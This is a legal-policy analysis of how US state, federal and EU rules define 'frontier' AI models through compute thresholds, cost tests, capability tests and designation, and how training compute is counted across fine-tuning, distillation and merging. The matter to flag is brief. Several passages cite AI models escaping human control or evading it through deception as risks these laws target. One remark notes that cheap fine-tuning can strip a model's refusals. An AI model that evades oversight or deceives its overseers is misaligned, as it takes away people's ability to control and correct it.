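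Novelty is harder to define for AI models than for chemicals, because benzene is the same substance whoever makes it, while almost every new model differs from the last. The regulator would need a rule for deciding when two models are similar enough to count as one. A law that covered only novel models would also stop covering a type of model once regulators understood it, even if they had learned that it could help someone make a nerve agent. A law using this criterion therefore needs a separate category for known dangers.

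The number of users is a good criterion when harm grows with use, as it might with bad medical advice. It works badly for weapons, since a single user may be enough to cause the harm, and for models that people download and run on their own machines, since the developer can count downloads but not users. *Legal Considerations* concludes that the context in which a model operates usually can't serve as a definition by itself, though it can indicate what kind of risk to expect. For example, a model that only the military uses creates different risks from one open to the public.

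#### Leaving the choice to an official

A legislature can also let an official decide which models to cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted in June, defines a "covered model" as one that the Secretary of Commerce has designated. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and then designate those models and developers.

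Under the draft, when setting the thresholds, the Secretary should give particular weight to whether a model can engage in, or presents a significant risk of, the activity that developers must report. That activity includes trying to escape human control, helping people acquire weapons and speeding up AI research in ways that could have serious security implications.

The Secretary needs to know what a model can do before designating it, but a developer has no duty to report its model's dangerous capabilities until the Secretary has designated it. Published test results might be enough for well-known models, but the Secretary may not know about a model that a little-known company has trained and not released. A designation system therefore works better alongside a simple automatic duty, such as notifying the government of any training run above a certain size.

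Designation can cover a model that no general rule would cover, and a developer knows exactly when its duties begin. But the official may act too late or favour some companies over others, and a company planning a new model can't predict how the official will decide.

### Executive Order 14110: a description and a number

Executive Order 14110 combined several of these criteria. Under its main definition, a "dual-use foundation model" was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be used in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at seriously risky tasks, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities, or evading human control through deception.

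A model also qualified if someone could "easily" modify it to perform these tasks. This covered a model trained to refuse dangerous requests if users could undo that training. The order didn't define "easily", and how easy a change is might depend on the skill and computing power of the person making it.

The definition sensibly described what the government feared, but companies couldn't use it to determine when to report. The reporting duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a dual-use foundation model, when there were no test results and perhaps no model. The order therefore instructed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Until it did, the duties applied to models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained primarily on biological sequence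 data.

While the placeholder applied, it replaced the description for reporting purposes, and the two covered different sets of models. The placeholder applied to "any model" above the threshold, so a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have triggered reporting even if it was useless for making weapons, while a language model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not have, even if it gave excellent instructions for making them. The biological threshold could also cover specialised models that had never been trained on the "broad data" that the main definition required.

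The word "primarily" made the placeholder's own boundary uncertain. If it means more than half, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations on data that is 45% biological would have met neither threshold, even though it would have used far more compute on biological data than many models above the lower one. A drafter could avoid this by applying the lower threshold to the compute used on biological data, regardless of what other data the model was trained on.

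The general threshold of 10^26 operations also served as a rough measure of novelty. *Legal Considerations* reports that the most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so a model above the threshold would have needed at least twice as much compute as any of them. No such model existed yet. Once developers start to pass a threshold, it no longer measures novelty, because it covers models that regulators already know well.

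### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

Whether a bill joins two criteria with "or" or "and" can greatly change which models it covers. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models that met either a compute threshold or a second test, while the final version required models to meet both the compute threshold and a different second test.

| More than 10^26 operations? | Meets the second test? | Tests joined by "or" | Tests joined by "and" |
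|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Inside | Inside |
| Yes | No | Inside | Outside |
| No | Yes | Inside | Outside |
| No | No | Outside | Outside |

If a law joins two tests with "or", it covers three of the four possible combinations of results, but only one if it joins them with "and". An extra test therefore never shrinks the category when added with "or" and never expands it when added with "and". Negotiators can easily forget this, because an extra criterion may sound like an extra safeguard either way.

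The May version's second test compared a model's expected performance on common benchmarks of general performance with that of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because the test used expected performance, a developer could in principle apply it before training, which is unusual for a capability criterion.

But it was hard to say what level of performance the test required. If the largest models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations, nobody had yet built the 2024 model in the comparison. Comparing newer models with those from 2024 would also have become harder over time. A benchmark can't show which models are better once most new ones score close to full marks, and the benchmarks in common use by then may never have been run on the 2024 models. The test also measured general performance, so a model that was mediocre overall but excellent at designing toxins could have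 fallen outside it.

For the final version's $100 million cost test, developers were to make their own reasonable assessment of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company that owned its chips would therefore have had to use the market price, even if its own costs were much lower.

Legislative staff presented the cost test as a protection for smaller companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill that already contained the test, answered complaints by stressing that the bill would affect only models costing over $100 million in computing power. The bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the cost threshold, so the agency could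 not have extended the law to cheaper models.

The effect of the cost test depends on the price of compute. Dividing $100 million by 10^26 operations gives $1 per 10^18 operations, and at that price a model reaches both thresholds at the same moment. If *p* is the price in dollars of 10^18 operations, then $100 million buys 10^26 / *p* operations. The final version therefore covered models above

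the larger of 10^26 and 10^26 / *p* operations.

As long as compute costs more than $1 per 10^18 operations, the cost test doesn't change which models the law covers. If the price falls to 25 cents, the law applies only to models trained with more than 4 × 10^26 operations.

If better methods also halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every year, a 2027 model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations would match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. The May version would have covered models trained with at least 1.25 × 10^25 operations. With the price at 25 cents and the agency's threshold unchanged, the final version would have covered only models above 4 × 10^26, a threshold 32 times higher. These rates are only illustrations, but the gap between the two versions' thresholds would have grown at any rate of progress, because better training methods lower the first and falling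 prices raise the second.

#### The same cost test with "or"

SB 3444, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, uses almost the same numbers and joins them the other way. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with a compute cost above $100 million. Using the same price for compute, this covers models above

the smaller of 10^26 and 10^26 / *p* operations.

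If compute costs $2 per 10^18 operations, a training run reaches $100 million at 5 × 10^25 operations, so the category starts at half the compute threshold. If the price falls below $1, the cost test adds nothing, because any run that costs $100 million has already passed 10^26 operations. The cost test in SB 3444 therefore matters less as prices fall, whereas the one in SB 1047 would have mattered more.

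Drafters should check what a definition triggers before deciding that a broad one is stricter. SB 3444, for example, would limit developers' liability for certain harms, so a company near the boundary might want its model to count as a frontier model. Widening the definition would extend the protection to more companies.

### The EU's upper tier

The EU AI Act uses compute, capability and designation, and gives each a different legal effect. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and other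 attacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing and, if discussions with the provider fail, to have it withdrawn from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, and the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that it expects the level to change as models improve. Some models will therefore always meet the standard, even if every model on the market is harmless. The definition also doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced". The standard is much lower if the top 20 count than if only the top two do.

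The compute presumption settles most cases without an answer to that question. But the threshold is fixed, while the standard is relative to the best models. As training runs grow, more models will pass 10^25 operations while lagging far behind the best, and the law will presume that they match the best. The Act lets the provider argue otherwise.

#### How a provider can rebut the presumption

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider may submit arguments with its notification to the Commission. It has to show that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks.

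According to the guidelines, the provider can make this case by arguing either that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones or that it does but still presents no systemic risk. For the first argument, the Commission expects benchmark results. A provider that hasn't finished training the model can submit forecasts instead, such as extrapolations from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. It will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so the case should be easier to make for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations than for one trained with 2 × 10^26.

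A provider making the second argument can't rely on safeguards. If a model could help someone make a weapon but its developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission still regards the risk as present and treats the refusals as part of the provider's duty to reduce it. Executive Order 14110 had the same rule. The rule makes sense because if safeguards took a model out of the category, the law would stop applying to the developer as soon as it complied, and nobody would have the power to check that the safeguards still worked.

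The procedure strongly favours caution. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects them, the duties date back to when the model first met the condition, so a provider can't delay its duties by submitting weak arguments.

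The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, but a model that was among the best in 2026 may be ordinary by 2029. Article 52 gives an express right to request reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. It gives no equivalent right to providers whose models entered the tier through the compute presumption. A drafter copying this system should either extend the right to those providers or state that a model stays in the tier for as long as it is on the market.

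#### Designation under Annex XIII

The second route into the tier, individual designation, is for models that the compute presumption misses. *Recital 111*, as the European Commission publishes it, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks, and describes individual designation as a complement to the thresholds. Another part of the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also supports designation on the grounds that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer after its release.

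Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market
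- the number of registered end users

The list contains almost every criterion in the table above, but it gives no weights, so a model could do poorly on five of them and still qualify. Only the criterion on reach includes a number. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. Even then, the Commission must decide whether to put the model in the tier. The threshold is fairly low for a popular service, and it counts only registered users, so a provider whose customers can use a model without an account may have many more users than the count shows.

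The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission confirms the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of all models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets, which helps companies that build on a model check its status.

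Designation matters most for a small model that performs as well as the largest ones. Suppose a developer trains such a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold. The model has high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them, so on a literal reading it belongs to the tier automatically. But under the guidelines only compute currently triggers the duty to notify, because the Commission hasn't yet adopted any other threshold. The developer could have the full duties of the tier without having to notify the Commission. In practice, the Commission would have to discover the model itself and designate it.

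### The fixed line in the US states

California, Illinois and New York chose a single threshold with no presumption or designation. In California's SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines the term in the same words, and New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same threshold. SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

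The American threshold of 10^26 is ten times the EU's 10^25, so a cluster that takes 116 days to reach the American threshold passes the EU one in less than 12. The thresholds also differ in legal effect. In the EU, a general-purpose model that passes the threshold is placed in the upper tier unless the provider rebuts the presumption, and a model can also be placed there without passing it. In the three states, a model must pass the threshold to count as frontier, and the developer of a foundation model that passes it cannot rebut the classification.

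The EU presumes that a language model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations belongs in the upper tier, even if it performs well below the best models. Its provider must notify the Commission and argue for its removal from that tier, while the state laws don't apply to it. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that performs poorly is subject to both the EU's rules and the state laws, but only the EU lets its developer argue that the model is ordinary. The EU's rules can cover the small model from the example above, which matches the best models, but none of the three state laws applies to it.

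California's legislature knew that its threshold would miss some dangerous models. In SB 53's findings, it says that the bill targets the "very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It adds that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The legislature therefore deliberately chose to wait, which is easier to defend if it can act quickly once new laws are needed.

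The state texts also differ on a small point of timing. Read literally, a model "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations only once its training run has passed that number. California's definition of a frontier developer, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, addresses this by including a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. Illinois refers to a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model using compute that meets the threshold, and doesn't mention intention. A company in the first week of a four-month run in Illinois could argue that it hasn't yet used that much. A court would probably reject the argument, because it would leave "initiates" with almost no effect, but California's wording avoids the dispute.

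### A fixed number or a capability test?

The argument for a fixed compute threshold is that it provides certainty. A start-up training a model with 10^24 operations knows that it is a hundred times below the American threshold and needn't pay for a legal opinion or a programme of tests. A large developer knows its duties before it pays for training. A judge can decide a dispute from records of which chips ran and for how long, without choosing between two sets of experts. A fixed threshold also leaves officials little room to extend the law to a company they dislike or to excuse one they favour.

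The best reply is that a compute threshold may clearly identify the wrong models. A company whose model falls just below the threshold has no duties, however dangerous the model is, and nobody has to show that it is safe. The certainty is also less useful to outsiders than to the developer, because someone who downloads a model can test what it does but usually can't tell how much compute went into it. SB 53 favors definitions that outsiders can verify, which counts partly against its compute threshold unless the state can inspect the developer's records.

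The seriousness of this objection depends on how often dangerous models fall below the threshold and on what the law does. If a missed model is exempt only from a duty to publish a report, the public loses some information, but if the definition also limits the government's power to stop a model, one mistake could be very harmful.

A capability test targets dangerous models more directly than a compute threshold does. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its developer used 10^24 operations or 10^27 to train it. A capability test also doesn't need revision each time someone finds a way to train with less compute. And it can exempt a large model that is good only at harmless things, which no compute threshold can do.

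A capability test, however, produces results too late for some of the most important duties. A law may require a developer to protect a model's weights from theft during training, but somebody may already have stolen them by the time the test results are ready. The developer also has the best access to the model and a financial interest in a low score. Forecasts help with timing, and the Commission's willingness to accept them shows that they can be used in a legal procedure, but they usually come from the same developer. Small companies would also have to pay for tests just to learn that the law doesn't apply to them, a cost they avoid under the compute threshold.

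These arguments favour compute as the first test but not as the only one. Duties that start during training need a criterion that developers can apply before training, and for now compute is the only one that does this reliably. Duties that start at release can depend on capability, since by then there is a model to test. For a law with a single definition, a drafter could join a number to a designation power with "or":

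> "Frontier model" means a foundation model that (a) its developer has trained, or intends to train, using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; or (b) the agency has designated, after hearing from the developer, because the model can perform a task listed in section X.

Small developers would have no duties under part (b) until the agency contacted them, so they couldn't break the law by accident. The agency would need the power to ask for test results from developers below the threshold, or it would face the same information problem as the Secretary of Commerce under Moran's draft. The listed tasks should describe dangerous abilities directly, such as helping a non-expert produce a nerve agent. Covering any model that performs as well as "a model described in part (a)" would be simpler, but it could include a small company's harmless chatbot, because part (a) includes every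 model above the threshold, however badly trained.

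## Counting training compute, including fine-tuning and distillation

A compute threshold gives certainty only if everyone counts the same operations. Counting is simple when one company trains a model in a single run, but harder when the developer continues training after the first run, another company modifies the model, or someone uses the model's output to train a smaller one.

### Estimating a total

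The Commission's formula of 6 × parameters × tokens applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Making a prediction for each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens:

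6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 operations

This is 16% below the US threshold of 10^26 but more than eight times the EU's 10^25. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces successful attempts. If this takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model under the US laws.

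That result depends on whether generating the model's attempts counts as part of reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, a quarter of the 2 × 10^25 operations is used for generation. Without that quarter, the total is 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The US laws count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the attempts, but this isn't explicit in any of them.

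A developer can also count from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods can give different totals for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add two operations per parameter per token. The chips would then perform 1.12 × 10^26 operations in the first run alone. The European Commission lets providers leave out this repeated work. The US laws don't mention it, so a developer could put its model on either side of the threshold by choosing a method.

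The formula also ignores the computation that relates each token to the others in the same input, which grows with the input's length. The Commission accepts the formula when the number of parameters in a model is well over a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input, a test that practically every language model passes. It seems to have miscopied the condition from the 2020 paper on scaling laws that it cites, which applies the test to the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) instead of its parameter count. A model with 400 billion parameters might have a width of about 16,000, which is far more than a twelfth of an 8,000-token input (667) but far less than a twelfth of a million-token input (83,000). The formula can therefore greatly underestimate the compute used to train on very long inputs.

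The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The margin mainly helps with estimates made before training, because the provider must keep tracking its actual use and notify the Commission if the total exceeds the threshold. The notification must give the total to two significant digits and explain the method. The US definitions include no margin of error.

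### The cumulative-compute clause

California's SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset), reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315, has the same clause, and so does New York's amended RAISE Act.

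The clause stops a developer from avoiding the law by dividing its training into stages. It also means a model can become a frontier model after its release. If the developer in the example had released its model after 8.4 × 10^25 operations of training and applied the reinforcement learning a year later, it would have to publish a transparency report by the time it released the new version.

The clause doesn't specify how to count several versions of one model. Suppose the developer makes ten specialised versions, using 5 × 10^24 operations on each. If it trains each version from the previous one, the tenth has a total of 1.34 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. If it trains all ten separately from the original, each has a total of 8.9 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold. The developer uses the same amount of compute in both cases, but the definition applies to individual models, not to a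 company's whole programme.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, changes "material modifications" to "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. This creates a problem for counting training compute. The bill's examples of substantial modification include releasing the weights and adding a new feature, but releasing weights involves no training, so it adds nothing to the total. If a developer spends another month training its model on general text without changing how it deploys the model, that work counts only if it is "fine-tuning", which the bill doesn't define.

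The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue criteria for substantial modifications, but they would have to follow the statutory definition. Replacing "other substantial modification" with "other training" in the compute clause would solve the problem.

### When a second company modifies the model

Suppose one company trains the model with 8.4 × 10^25 operations and a second company applies the 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The clause counts "the original training run" without specifying who must carry it out, so under its most natural reading the total is still 1.04 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

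The frontier developer is harder to identify. California's definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The first company used 8.4 × 10^25 operations and the second used 2 × 10^25, so neither qualifies. On this reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, and nobody has any duties. The second company could qualify only if building on a model counted as using the computing power that produced it, which is a strained reading of "used".

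Illinois and the FRONTIER Act don't specify who must have used the computing power, so the first company's computing power might count toward the second company's total and make the second company a frontier developer.

That reading would close the gap, but it could cover far too many companies. A start-up might download a model that already exceeds 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with 10^22 more, which would cost $20,000 at the earlier illustrative price of $2 per 10^18 operations. If the start-up inherited the whole total, it would have to publish a transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A court could avoid this result by holding that a small adjustment isn't "training" a frontier model, or that "the developer" in the compute clause means the company that did the original run. The texts support either argument, but neither is certain to succeed.

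Companies might also divide the work deliberately, with one doing the original training and a sister company doing the rest. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which would probably cover this arrangement. California's law has no such definition. It combines the revenues of affiliated companies when deciding whether a developer is large, but doesn't mention combining their compute.

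A drafter can avoid most of these disputes by separating the model's total from the duties of whoever modifies it:

> A model's total includes all computing used to train any earlier model whose weights its training started from, no matter who trained that earlier model. A person who modifies another person's model is its frontier developer only if the modification used more than X operations.

If X is too high, a second company can train a model past the threshold without taking on any duties, and if it is too low, the law covers ordinary customers who adapt models for their own use.

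### Different rules for derived models

#### SB 1047's separate threshold

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* records that the final version covered a model created by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a committee analysis of an earlier version, contains the same compute threshold without the cost test. It defines fine-tuning broadly, as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data.

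Like the bill's $100 million test, this cost test would have mattered only after prices fell, in this case below about 33 cents per 10^18 operations.

The bill also defined a "covered model derivative", which included unmodified copies of a covered model and copies with lighter fine-tuning, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A start-up that spent $20,000 fine-tuning someone else's covered model would thus have made a derivative, not a new covered model.

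The fine-tuning rule applied only if the original was already a covered model. If a company had added 5 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 8.4 × 10^25, the rule would not have applied, even though the total was 1.34 × 10^26. The bill had no clause on cumulative compute, so it was unclear whether the new model counted as "trained" with that total.

#### The RAISE Act's distillation clause

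Distillation usually creates a new set of weights, so rules about modifying a model may not cover it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, counted a model as a frontier model if its developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a large frontier model and its compute cost exceeded $5 million.

The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded a student model as large as its teacher. It probably also excluded a student that matched its teacher only in chemistry, even if chemistry was the dangerous capability. A developer that used a larger model to score a smaller one's attempts during reinforcement learning could argue that this was not supervised learning. "Compute cost" covered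 only the final training run, so the cost of generating the teacher's output didn't count toward the $5 million.

The definition of a "large developer" limited the clause further. A company had duties only if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was one it had distilled for $6 million would have had no duties. In practice the clause mostly covered small models from companies that had already spent heavily on large ones. Gluck likewise observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the act extended coverage to smaller derived models but narrowed the range of developers through its cost threshold.

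New York removed the distillation clause before the act took effect. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she objected in her memorandum to broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments removed both the clause and the dollar threshold for frontier models, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. In their place, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the cumulative-compute clause, which counts modifications to an earlier model but doesn't mention using that model's output to train another.

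#### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. With a fixed threshold, a company that fine-tuned a large model could become a provider after using much less data than one that fine-tuned a small model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and its FAQ describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional.

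If the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, a modifier that uses more than one third of the original's training compute takes on the duties of that tier and must notify the Commission. If the original model is outside the tier, such a modifier has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's total training compute, and can't estimate it, must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of that total. For a systemic-risk model, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the original model used 2 × 10^26 operations, a third of its total would be 6.7 × 10^25, or 20 times higher. The modifier therefore has a strong reason to ask the original provider for the total.

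The EU guidelines are clearer than the US laws about inherited compute. A developer that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them in its total. But the one-third rule can still leave a gap like California's. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so by the indicative test it isn't a provider. If it didn't know the original total and couldn't estimate it, the fallback would make it a provider, because the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model would be 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

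The one-third test also measures danger poorly. A company could use very little compute, far less than a third of the original amount, to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. That might significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold had the same weakness.

#### The same models under each rule

Suppose the original is the model from the worked example, trained with 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and every law covers it. A second company, which has trained no other large model, makes one of the derived models in the table. The table shows whether that company would have duties as the new model's developer or provider. The distilled model has 150 billion parameters and learns from 7 trillion tokens generated by the original, so its own training takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations and costs $12.6 million at $2 per 10^18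 operations.

| Derived model | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | SB 315 and FRONTIER Act | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with 10^22 operations | No | No | Probably not | Arguable | No |
| Fine-tuned with 4 × 10^25 operations | Yes | No | Probably not | Arguable | Yes, upper tier |
| Distilled with 6.3 × 10^24 operations | No | No | No | No | Yes, upper tier if the data is private |

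For the heavily fine-tuned model, SB 1047 and the EU guidelines give the same result because the EU threshold, a third of the original model's 1.04 × 10^26 operations, is about 3.5 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. A larger original model would raise the EU threshold but not SB 1047's. If the original had used 10^27 operations, the EU threshold would be 3.3 × 10^26, and a company that added 4 × 10^25 would be responsible under SB 1047 but not under the EU's indicative test.

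The original RAISE Act would not cover the distilled model, but only because someone other than the original developer made it. If the original developer had distilled it, the act would have treated it as another frontier model from a large developer. Under SB 53, the distilled model on its own is at one-sixteenth of the compute threshold whoever makes it, although the original developer still has duties for the larger model.

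### What else goes into the count

#### Synthetic data and distillation

The European Commission's count for the distilled model includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (data that a model generates for training), unless that data is publicly accessible. Providers don't have to include the compute used to train the teacher model.

For the original model to generate 7 trillion tokens takes about

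2 × (4 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) = 5.6 × 10^24 operations.

Adding the distilled model's own training gives 1.19 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the developer kept only the best tenth of the generated text, it would also have to count the compute used to generate the rest. To obtain 7 trillion usable tokens, it would need to generate 70 trillion, and the total would rise to about 6.2 × 10^25.

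Publishing the 7 trillion tokens would bring the total back down to 6.3 × 10^24 without changing the model. The Commission excludes public data because a provider may not be able to tell synthetic text from other text online. That reasoning makes sense for a company that collects text from the web, but less for one that generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute it used to do so.

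The generation rule applies to the systemic-risk threshold. For models outside that tier, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A provider may therefore need two totals for one model, one for the 10^23 test of generality and a larger one for the 10^25 test of systemic risk. The US clause doesn't mention synthetic data, so a regulator could argue that generating it is part of "computing for the original training run", and a developer could reply that it was preparation for the run.

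#### Discarded work

The Commission excludes compute used for experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, such as a failed attempt at generating data. It also excludes compute used to evaluate the model, to test whether people can make it misbehave, and to train auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

A failed section of the main run is harder to classify. Suppose the developer of the example model finds a fault, discards work that took 2 × 10^25 operations, and resumes from an earlier saved copy. Its chips have performed 1.04 × 10^26 operations, but only 8.4 × 10^25 of them shaped the finished model. The Commission's general rule counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests the lower figure. The US laws count the computing power a developer used to train the model, which could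 mean either figure.

#### Merged models

Developers can combine models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. The Commission requires them to count the compute used to train all the weights they combine. If two models each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^26 under this rule, which is above the American threshold, although neither original exceeded it.

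The guidelines don't cover merged models that share an ancestor. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations, makes two versions with 5 × 10^24 more for each, and merges them. Adding the two totals gives 1.1 × 10^26, but this counts the base model twice. The sensible figure is 6 × 10^25, the number of operations the developer performed. The US clause refers to a single "original training run" and a single "preceding foundation model", so it isn't clear that it covers the second parent of a merged model.

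#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. The Commission provides no separate formula for this design, but its general method is to count the operations that training actually performs, so the calculation uses the number of active parameters.

Counting all of a model's parameters, rather than only those it uses for each token, can greatly overstate its training compute. For example, a model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for each token and train on 35 trillion tokens. Based on its active parameters, training takes 1.05 × 10^25 operations, barely above the EU threshold. Based on all its parameters, the formula gives 2.1 × 10^26, more than double the American threshold. A statute that used the dense formula would therefore cover many models whose training compute was far below the threshold.

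#### Number formats

Chips can store numbers at different levels of precision, and they usually perform low-precision operations faster. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may finish training sooner, but its compute total stays the same. If the developer estimates compute from hardware use, it has to use the chips' peak speed for the number format used in training. If it enters the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run on chips that work twice as fast in 8 bits, its estimate will be half the true total.

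The US definitions cover "integer or floating-point operations". The EU Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a provider that trained partly with integer operations could argue that these don't count. The Commission would probably disagree, since its rule is to count all operations equally, but a drafter can prevent the argument by copying the US phrase.

#### Computing at the time of use

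None of these totals includes the computing a model uses to answer questions after its release, though a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer. The example model needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to produce 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as many to reason through a million. Its capabilities may differ greatly between the two cases even though its training total is the same.

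The original RAISE Act dealt with this by requiring a large developer's safety protocol to describe tests of whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by running the model with more computational resources. The amended act's list of what a safety framework must contain doesn't mention such tests. A duty would still handle the issue better than the definition would, because a developer can't know before training how long its customers will let a model run.

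### Who can check a total

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as easy to measure, monitor and verify. That is true of a single run if the inspector has the developer's records. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders usually know the number of training tokens only if the developer publishes it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know which model the customer trained or how much of the work the customer discarded.

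Training compute is even harder to count for derived models. A company that distils a model through a paid online service may not know how many parameters the teacher model has, so it can't easily calculate how much compute went into generating the data. When a company fine-tunes a model it can reach only through such a service, it may be unclear who is modifying the model. The European Commission would decide that case by case, and says control of the weights may be an important factor.

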